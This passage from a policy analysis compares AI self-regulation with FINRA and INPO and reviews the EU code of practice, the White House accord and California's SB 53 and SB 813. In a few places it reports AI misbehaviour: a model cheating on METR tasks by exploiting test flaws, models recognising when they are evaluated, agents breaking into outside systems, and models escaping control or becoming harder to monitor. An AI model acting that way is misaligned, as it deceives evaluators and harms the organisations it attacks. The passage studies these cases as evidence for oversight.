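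The SEC supervises FINRA in turn. Most changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, usually after public comment. A punished broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. These checks protect the public from lenient self-regulation and small firms from abuse.

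Even so, FINRA has missed serious wrongdoing. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business largely outside their authority. The SEC missed it too. An AI body that looked only at models awaiting release could likewise miss a more dangerous one that the developer was already using internally.

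The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a closer match for a plan without formal government oversight. Operators created it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every American nuclear operator belongs. Teams that include engineers from other plants visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO reports the grades to chief executives in front of their peers, who can be harsh on a company that endangers everyone else's business.

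Plants always risked more than embarrassment in these visits. The federal nuclear regulator could close a plant, and King and Lenox noted that it once did so after INPO shared its assessment. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law makes the owners of every reactor contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor, so each operator has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others behave.

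| | FINRA | INPO | SAFA, according to the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do firms have to take part? | Yes, by law | All operators do | Undecided |
| Does a public authority review its rules? | The SEC approves most of them | No, but a regulator sets separate safety rules | Not in the plan |
| What can it do to a careless member? | Fine, suspend or expel it | Give a low grade, with financial consequences | Not set out |
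| Can a regulator step in? | The SEC | The nuclear regulator | No regulator is part of the plan |
| Do members pay for each other's failures? | Partly, through a fund for customers of failed brokers | Yes, after a large accident | No such arrangement |

Suppose that two weeks before a launch, SAFA told a member that its biological test was inadequate. A broker in that position would face a regulator that could shut it down, and a nuclear operator would know that its peers might have to pay for an accident. A SAFA member could leave and sell the model the next day, though it would lose whatever reputation membership brings.

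AI developers share some of the consequences of each other's mistakes. When one company's agents break into somebody's computers, customers and politicians become more suspicious of the whole industry. But competition discourages developers from sharing what they learn from those mistakes. Most nuclear operators had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so an engineer could explain a safety improvement to another plant without losing a customer. An AI developer that told its rivals why its latest training run went wrong might help them overtake it.

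Competition law is another obstacle. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes that companies meet regularly to set standards under the White House accord, and that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. SEC supervision has helped protect financial self-regulators from some such claims. Without a supervisor or a specific exemption, SAFA would take a legal risk if it punished a member for launching too soon.

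INPO's example also points to a limit on how much even a successful SAFA could do for public trust. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages operators to be frank but leaves outsiders knowing little. Emergency shutdowns at American plants became much rarer after 1979, but the government also tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit.

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes from finance that a self-regulatory body can be part of AI regulation but never all of it, and this lesson fits both histories. SAFA could still be useful in that role by working out rules on incidents and auditors that a government later makes compulsory. This would be faster than having officials start from nothing.

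### Who sits on the committees

Big companies dominate many standards committees because drafting takes years of meetings, and an employer has to pay for the time. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 members of Europe's joint AI committee came from companies or consultancies. European law gives consumer groups and trade unions access to the work and some funding, but no vote at CEN.

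SAFA would concentrate this influence further, because three developers would choose its first leaders. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but questioned who would draft them, who could take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and would leave each company responsible for its own products.

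If Meta and most developers of open models stay outside the first round of the reported plan, the founders will bear the early costs and their rivals won't, which doesn't quite fit the usual story about barriers to entry. The danger is that a rival might later build a model that crosses SAFA's benchmark and become subject to rules that suit the founders' technology. For instance, a rule might assume that a developer can switch off every copy of its model, which developers that publish their weights can't do.

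The reply to these complaints is that the companies have the expertise. They have run more dangerous-capability tests on these models than anyone else, and they know which tests give meaningless results. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, three specialists, two of them former senior US government AI officials, accept that the people who can test frontier models well increasingly work in the private sector. A committee without them would probably write a bad test of a model's dangerous biological capabilities.

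That is a good argument for having company experts in the room, but it doesn't justify letting their employers choose the chair or control the budget. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists suggest that neutral funders pay for the people who define "safe" and "tested", while companies pay for shared testing tools. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

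Separate funding wouldn't remove every conflict of interest, because an expert seconded from a developer still expects to go back there. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, though the specialists warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. The simplest improvement on the reported plan would be to publish each draft standard with the objections to it, so that outsiders could see whether the founders kept rejecting the changes that would cost them most.

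Governments also have some expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offered to help developers establish practices that could later inform formal standards, and said it wasn't seeking to impose requirements. A body like this could supply independent drafters, but it would need enough of them to be able to challenge a developer's experts on the details.

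### How wide the error bars are

In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. The model sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in the test instead of doing the work, and METR's estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it scored the cheating.

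Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model that could complete a 40-hour task. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall far below the threshold if runs with cheating counted as failures, and far above it if they counted as successes. The first scoring rule assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and the second assumes that it could. METR can't easily find out which assumption is true. A standard could require every auditor to use the same rule, and they would then agree with each other, but they could all be wrong.

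Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. An auditor can therefore no longer assume that a model will behave in a test as it would in real use, although recognising a test doesn't mean that it will behave differently.

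Standardisation could make this worse. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test, whose conditions were fixed and public, and to run their pollution controls fully only then. An AI model could do something similar even if its developer were honest, because descriptions of a published test could end up in the model's training data. A better standard would, like an exam syllabus, specify the subjects, the difficulty and the marking, and leave testers to write new questions in secret each time.

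Sample size is a more ordinary problem. Suppose the imaginary biological test compares 40 volunteers who use the model with 40 who don't, and 25% succeed with the model and 10% without it. The gap is 15 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points. If the limit were 10 points, nobody could say with confidence whether the model had crossed it. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points either way would take nearly 900 volunteers, and the developer would need to repeat the test for its next model.

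Even with a perfect measurement, the committee would still have to decide where to put the limit. Whether a 10-point rise in novices' success is tolerable depends on how much harm people will accept in exchange for the model's benefits. A company's engineers have no special expertise in that question, and setting the limit is the part of the job that an industry body has the weakest claim to do.

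### What a committee could write now

Many useful requirements don't depend on resolving this uncertainty. It is greatest for the limits that would stop a launch, and much smaller for what a developer has to record and report.

| Requirement | Could a standard set it now? | What would still need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Report a serious incident within a fixed number of hours | Yes | Which near misses count |
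| Keep the exact model tested, its settings and the test records | Yes | How long to keep them |
| Publish the range of results and how testers scored cheating | Yes | What to withhold for security |
| Repeat the biological test after a major update | Mostly | Which updates are major |
| Withhold any model that helps novices more than a fixed amount | No | The measurement and the limit |

Tam explains in *United States* that California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Australia plans to make rapid notification compulsory but has not yet defined which companies and models the law will cover.

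The Australian plan came out on the same day as a government review's recommendations on an OpenAI agent that had got into an Australian government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate. A reporting standard could have specified whom OpenAI had to tell, how soon and with what details, and writing it would not have required knowing how capable the agent was.

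Incident reports would also help with the harder standards. If developers described their failures in a common format, researchers could check whether models that did well in tests caused fewer problems in use. Committees currently have very little evidence about which tests predict such problems.

Most of SAFA's reported jobs, including incident reports and qualifications for auditors, are in this feasible group. That makes the plan more realistic than its name suggests, but it leaves out the question that worries people most. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that Hassabis' proposal would evaluate whether models are dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are" (quoted in thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*). This is a little unfair to the mandatory stage of the original proposal, in which a model that failed could not be released.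 It fits SAFA better, since nobody has said what SAFA could do about a failure.

A committee that can't set a threshold could still decide who bears the burden of uncertain results. It might require a developer to apply the stricter safeguards whenever the plausible range of results includes the danger level. GPT-5.6 Sol would then count as a 270-hour model until somebody showed otherwise. This rule would delay some harmless models, giving developers a strong reason to pay for better measurements. It would also tempt them to choose tests that produce reassuringly narrow ranges, so someone other than the developer would have to choose the tests.

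## What does official endorsement add to the European code of practice?

Public authorities have formally assessed and accepted the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties it covers are law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that breach those duties. By early December it had questioned more than 30 companies, and nobody had reported a fine.

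### From the AI Act to a signature

The code acquired its legal role in stages:

1. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. Each must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Companies with the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.
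2. The Commission appointed independent experts to turn these duties into a code. According to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), 13 experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers. They finished in July 2025.
3. The Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed whether the code covered the Act's duties. The Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025, which Digital Policy Alert summarises, found the code adequate.
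4. Each company then decided whether to sign the code or show in some other way that it complied.
5. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. For models already on the market, it has to wait until August 2027.

The Commission accepted the code about three weeks after its publication, whereas Britain's Office of Fair Trading took more than a year to complete the first stage of its first three approvals. The AI Office had organised the drafting of the European code, so most of the argument took place before publication. But the AI Office was therefore assessing a text it had helped to produce.

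The Act originally let the Commission go further and give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, according to the version of Article 56 in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the 2026 amending law removed this power on the grounds that codes "have limited legal effect".

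### Less protection than a harmonised standard

Legal writers disagree about whether a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) claims that it is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* rejects this, because the Act lets companies "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance but reserves the presumption for harmonised standards.

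The Act's wording supports the second view. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the code's stated objectives, which include a warning that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". That warning doesn't settle the dispute, since a presumption isn't conclusive either.

Suppose a developer followed all the code's steps for biological testing, but the AI Office still thought its safeguards inadequate. Under a harmonised standard, the developer would be presumed to have complied, and the AI Office would have to show otherwise. Under the code, the developer can only offer its adherence as evidence of compliance. The practical difference may be small, because the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for following a code it had called adequate.

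| Route | What the developer has to show | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the code | That it follows the code | The Commission concentrates on checking adherence |
| Use its own method | How its measures meet the Act's duties | Freedom over methods, but probably more questions |
| Follow a harmonised standard | That it meets the standard | A legal presumption of compliance |

So far, frontier developers can use only the first two routes. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies write the technical standards, which are behind schedule.

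The Commission describes the benefits of signing the code in its *General FAQ*. It promised to treat signatories that couldn't implement everything immediately as acting in good faith, and signatories can withdraw at any time. Companies that don't sign have to report their own measures, and the Commission expects them to explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models.

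That comparison gives the code some influence over companies that rejected it. A non-signatory whose biological test is easier than the code's doesn't automatically break the law, but it has to explain why its test is good enough. A company that stayed out of the Seoul commitments didn't have to give anyone such an explanation.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to companies with the most advanced models. Its lead authors assumed this would mean about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10^25 calculations during training, could soon cover hundreds of models.

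Each signatory has to write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office. For biological risk, the framework must describe a series of risk levels, the safeguards each would require, and when the developer expects its models to reach the next level. Before releasing a model, the developer must identify and analyse its risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.

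| Part of the chapter | What the code settles | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | It must define risk levels and the safeguards for each | Where to put the levels |
| Risk assessment | The developer must complete one before release and act on the result | How much risk is acceptable |
| External evaluation | Independent evaluators must test the model, with exceptions | Which evaluators to hire |
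| Incident reports | The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The initial judgement that an incident is serious |
| Responsibility | The company must assign four roles and give them resources | Who fills the roles |

Under the code, the developer still makes the hardest decisions, including where to set the threshold for biological risk. In Ayres and Braithwaite's model of enforced self-regulation, a regulator would approve each firm's own rules. The Commission has approved only a common template, and a developer can launch a model without waiting for permission.

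A signatory can still amend its framework. If it raised its biological threshold shortly before a launch, it would have to record how and why in a dated log, and the amended framework would still have to be at least "state-of-the-art". The AI Office could challenge the change for falling short of that standard. Outsiders would find it harder to challenge, because the developer has to publish only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only where necessary.

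The rule on external evaluation is stricter than the Seoul commitments, which a company could meet by disclosing that it involved no outsiders. But a signatory can skip external evaluation if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed, or if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty. Only a few hundred people do this work full-time, so developers may use the second exception often. The code also doesn't change who pays the evaluators.

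The deadlines for incident reports leave less room for judgement. A developer must file its first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public. Australia, which did not require such reports, complained that OpenAI's disclosure of a different incident was inadequate. The European rules are meant to produce early disclosure, but two incidents are too few to show that they caused it.

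### Interpreting Commitment 8

Commitment 8 requires a company to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk. More than 15 months after the code appeared, the Commission's technology department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this commitment, even though it looks like one of the easier ones to keep.

The commitment has three measures. A company must assign responsibilities, provide the people, money, information and computing power to carry them out, and promote a healthy attitude to risk among its staff. The report concentrates on the first measure, where its authors thought companies most needed clarification. That measure divides responsibility into four roles:

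- Risk ownership means managing the risk. In the biological case, this might fall to the head of research.
- Support and monitoring might fall to a chief risk officer, who would help the research team and watch how it handled the risk.
- Oversight might fall to a committee of the board.
- Assurance might fall to internal auditors, who would check that the process worked.

The report interprets these roles using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the measure. It also draws on general principles of EU law and on practice in other safety-critical industries, and includes a detailed checklist for companies.

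The method used to interpret the code could decide a dispute. Suppose a chief risk officer objects to a launch because the biological test was too easy, and the chief executive overrules her without giving a reason. On a literal reading, the company may have complied, because it filled all four roles and gave her a budget. A reading based on the code's purpose could lead to the opposite conclusion, because an officer whom management can ignore does little to control the risk. The code includes an instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose, but a company's lawyers will still prefer the reading that suits their client.

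A checklist should help a company that wants to comply and doesn't know how, but it could also help one that only wants to look compliant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses similar criteria to score developers, such as whether the framework provides for an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee on risk. An assessor can confirm from a document that these roles and bodies exist, but not that anyone listens to the people in them.

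### Who signed

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as the software company ServiceNow, probably have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, so its commitments are easy for them to make. Google signed but warned publicly that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe.

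xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If the code did go beyond the Act, Meta had a reasonable ground for refusing, because a voluntary code shouldn't add duties that legislators never passed. But the Act's duties still apply to Meta. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories either.

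Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the same developers' frameworks before and after they signed the code. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index offers some indirect evidence. Meta did not sign, but its framework was among those that became fuller as legal deadlines approached. European law therefore probably mattered more than signing, although American law was also pressing developers to write fuller frameworks.

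The index's grades for safety frameworks don't closely match which companies signed the code either. Meta, which didn't sign, got a better grade than Mistral, which did. The reviewers may have missed documents that companies sent only to the AI Office. Still, a customer who knew only that a developer had signed could have inferred little about the quality of its published framework.

### Enforcement since August 2026

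Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In May, a spokesman said that OpenAI was offering access but that talks with Anthropic hadn't reached that stage, the American broadcaster KFGO reported. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe.

The Commission can now demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also impose a fine of up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies whose turnover exceeds €500 million. According to Mondaq, ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer can lead to a fine on the same scale.

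Even so, the Commission describes informal talks with developers as "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It plans to start with persuasion and use its enforcement powers if talks fail, like the regulators in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, which Boursorama quoted in *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations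 à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

Virkkunen later said that about ten companies had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission also sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model, which could eventually limit a developer's freedom to choose an easy test.

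OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into outside organisations' systems. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

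These are sensible questions, but the companies supply the answers. The Commission can check those answers by evaluating a model itself or hiring independent experts to do so. Rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Nobody had reported an evaluation under these rules by early December.

Staffing may be part of the reason. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The people who wrote the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

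A panel of 60 outside scientists also advises the AI Office, and held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. Its members include Miles Brundage, who proposed the four levels of AI audits, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, one of the assessors OpenAI has chosen. Members declare their interests, but regulators and developers draw on the same few experts.

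### Legal backing or negotiated paperwork

Supporters of the code can point out that the Commission didn't have to accept what OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered. By contrast, when Z.ai failed to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul, no authority could demand one. The Commission's requests also suggest that signing the code doesn't protect a company from scrutiny, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed all of it.

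The code makes the Commission's legal powers easier to use. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but leaves room for dispute about what that involves. If a signatory released a model without an outside biological test, the AI Office could point to the provision it had ignored and ask which exception applied. Without the code, officials would have to work out from scratch what each developer should have done.

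Critics can reply that industry helped shape those provisions. Corporate Europe Observatory complained in 2025 that developers had their own workshops with the experts drafting the code, while most other participants had less access. One lobbying submission described unrestricted access for outside evaluators as far beyond current practice and proposed that the code accept alternatives such as bug bounties. The final text keeps outside evaluation but includes the exceptions.

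Meta's refusal and Google's misgivings suggest that the code, though negotiated, isn't wholly a concession to industry. Some of the companies' objections may also have been right, because they know what an outside test involves. xAI's choice is harder to explain away, because it accepted the safety chapter and rejected the other two, although the institute's reviewers gave its safety framework a D. xAI may have planned to improve, or it may have expected the safety chapter to require little of it.

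In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, make the stronger criticism that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and the computing power used in training. They want to keep the code, but they ask the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

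Verification need not be expensive at first. Checking ten developers would cost $3 million to $6 million, at Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their most basic audit. The Commission would still have to find the experts. But if it repeated even one developer's biological test and compared the result with the model report, other developers would have more reason to make their own reports accurate.

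The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may also show how far the Act reaches. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't cover models still in testing, because it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but told reporters that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. By signing the code, both companies accepted that they should manage risks during development as well as after release. If a court sided with the lawyers, the companies would face no penalty for breaking that part of the code, much like the promises they made in Seoul.

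## What do the American accord and laws of 2026 require, and who can enforce them?

As of early December 2026, California's attorney general could sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework and seek up to $1 million for each violation. The White House accord of 29 September received far more publicity but has no penalties. Most of the other American rules were still bills or had not yet taken effect. They differ mainly in whether an outsider has to examine a developer's work, and whether that outsider can assess whether the developer's promises were good enough.

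### The White House accord

The accord is one page long. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
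2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

As National Law Review points out, many regulated industries already use this structure. Its weakness is that auditors check whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company intended to run an easy biological test, an auditor could truthfully report that the test met this standard.

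According to National Law Review, the accord has no legal force and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, though Trump called it "morally binding". Companies don't have to publish the audit reports, so the public may have to trust their claims that they passed. The signatories accepted that it might make sense later to "codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The companies agreed on deadlines when they met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. The companies committed to having "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, but made the weaker promise that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

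The order of these dates is odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will use. The board committee probably won't have a full audit to read in January, since Brundage and colleagues expect even their most basic audit to take weeks to a few months. The first reviews will therefore mostly concern plans and appointments. Still, the deadlines make one promise easy to check, because a journalist can ask each company on 1 January to name its auditor, and a company that refused would look bad.

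The administration may yet propose something firmer. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February, to work out how the government should handle AI, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks, including biosecurity and the control of models.

### Who counts as an independent auditor?

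Avani Desai objected in Fortune that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it was judging. Another might agree a narrow scope with its auditor, and customers could then mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

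Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain business from a rule that favoured accredited assessors. But her complaint is correct, and National Law Review lists the same omissions. Anthropic could meet the accord's third commitment with METR, whose findings it can't veto. It could also try to use Accenture, a business partner that it pays directly, and no official has the job of deciding whether Accenture is independent enough.

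Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose conflicts of interest and have their work reviewed by outsiders. The signatories could adopt all of these requirements voluntarily, since they promised to meet regularly to develop standards. SAFA, the body that three of them are planning, might do the same. In either case, companies that need auditors would help decide who qualifies.

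### How SB 53 gives a company's own promise legal force

California passed SB 53 in 2025, and the law has applied since January 2026. Its main duties cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for state legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

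The law requires the framework to cover subjects including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. A catastrophic risk is one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

If a developer publishes a framework that promises a biological test before every release, skipping the test breaks state law. The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty that depends on how serious the violation was. The developer can also face a penalty for a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risks. But no official decides beforehand whether the test is hard enough or the threshold is sensible.

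This makes a promise more believable but a precise promise riskier to make. If a developer promised to test the model with its refusals switched off and to delay the launch if novices' success rose by more than 10 percentage points, the attorney general could prove a breach from the test records. The attorney general would struggle to prove a breach if the developer had promised only to "consider appropriate testing". Developers must address the subjects on the compulsory list, but the law punishes them much more readily for breaking a promise than for making a weak one.

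A developer can also change its framework, and has up to 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. It could raise its threshold for biological risk, launch the model and explain the change three weeks later. A signatory of the European code would at least have to keep its amended framework "state-of-the-art".

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after California began to require compliance. There is no evidence that the law prompted the change, but a company reconsidering an expensive promise now has both a legal and a commercial reason to delete it.

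The penalty is small for companies of this size. Suppose the developer in the earlier example gains $100 million by launching before it finishes its biological tests. With a one-in-eight chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $125,000. To cancel the gain, the attorney general would have to prove a hundred separate violations and win the maximum for each. SB 53 is therefore more likely to deter a developer through embarrassment, or through staff who don't want to break the law, than through its penalties.

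The attorney general may also have trouble discovering a breach. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor would have had access to any material it reasonably needed, and the results would have gone to the attorney general. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill became law, so the attorney general has to rely on published documents, incident reports and employees who speak up. The law protects those employees from retaliation in some circumstances.

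SB 53 could give parts of the White House accord more force than the federal government did. If OpenAI committed in its published framework to a yearly outside audit of its controls, California could penalise it for cancelling the audit. A developer that intends to keep the accord has little to lose by copying its new commitments into its framework, so whether the signatories do this would be a useful sign of how seriously they take those commitments.

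### What SB 813 does

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second Californian law, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. It does not require developers to undergo third-party evaluations of their AI. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework", which is more accurate than its description of the law as establishing "independent, third-party evaluations", since that makes them sound mandatory.

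GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the California law, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising expert AI auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants must show their qualifications and explain their proposed tests and methods. The agency will consider whether they have enough technical experts, handle conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. The agency must also set out how it would suspend an IVO, for instance for misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity.

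The agency accredits the auditor but does not approve the developer's framework or model, and it must publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding or governance, but the law doesn't require it to report its findings about any developer.

An IVO can accept money from a company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rule prevents the most obvious kind of bribery. But it doesn't stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, because a developer that dislikes one IVO's report can hire another the following year. The agency could address some of this problem in its criteria, since the law requires it to consider whether financial relationships affect an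 auditor's judgement.

The law also sets out how courts should treat an audit when someone sues over harm from an AI system. The fact that the auditor followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so it may help the developer but doesn't decide the outcome. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the developer. The developer can tell the jury that an auditor had examined its safeguards, and the hospital can reply that the auditor missed the weakness.

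### What earlier versions of SB 813 contained

Many descriptions of SB 813 are out of date because legislators rewrote it several times. For example, GovBuddy's summary still describes a state commission that isn't in the final text, which appears directly below the summary. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how the bill changed.

| Version | Who would recognise the auditors | What they would do | Effect in a lawsuit |
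|---|---|---|---|
| First version | The attorney general | Certify AI models and applications | A presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care |
| Later draft | A new state commission | Carry out their own plans for reducing AI risks | No presumption |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | Assess whether systems go well beyond legal requirements | No presumption |
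| Signed law | The Government Operations Agency | Audit developers that choose to hire them | An audit is relevant evidence |

The presumption in the first version was rebuttable, so an injured person could still win with enough evidence that the developer had been careless. But it would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification, unlike anything Britain's consumer codes offered firms. Suppose a developer faced claims of $1 billion and had a 20% chance of losing. If a certificate cut that chance to 10%, it would save the developer $100 million on average, far more than the audit would cost.

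Such a large reward would also have encouraged developers to seek the most lenient certifier, and victims would have borne the harm from its mistakes. The attorney general would have had to judge each certifier's plan for handling risks such as biological weapons and models that escape control. Removing the presumption was therefore a sensible way to protect victims, though it left developers with much less reason to volunteer.

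The June 2026 version would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Its members would have included people from AI businesses, an academic, a workers' representative and the attorney general or a deputy. The commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" for meeting state law and an "advanced safety standard" for doing substantially better. IVOs would have applied the advanced standard.

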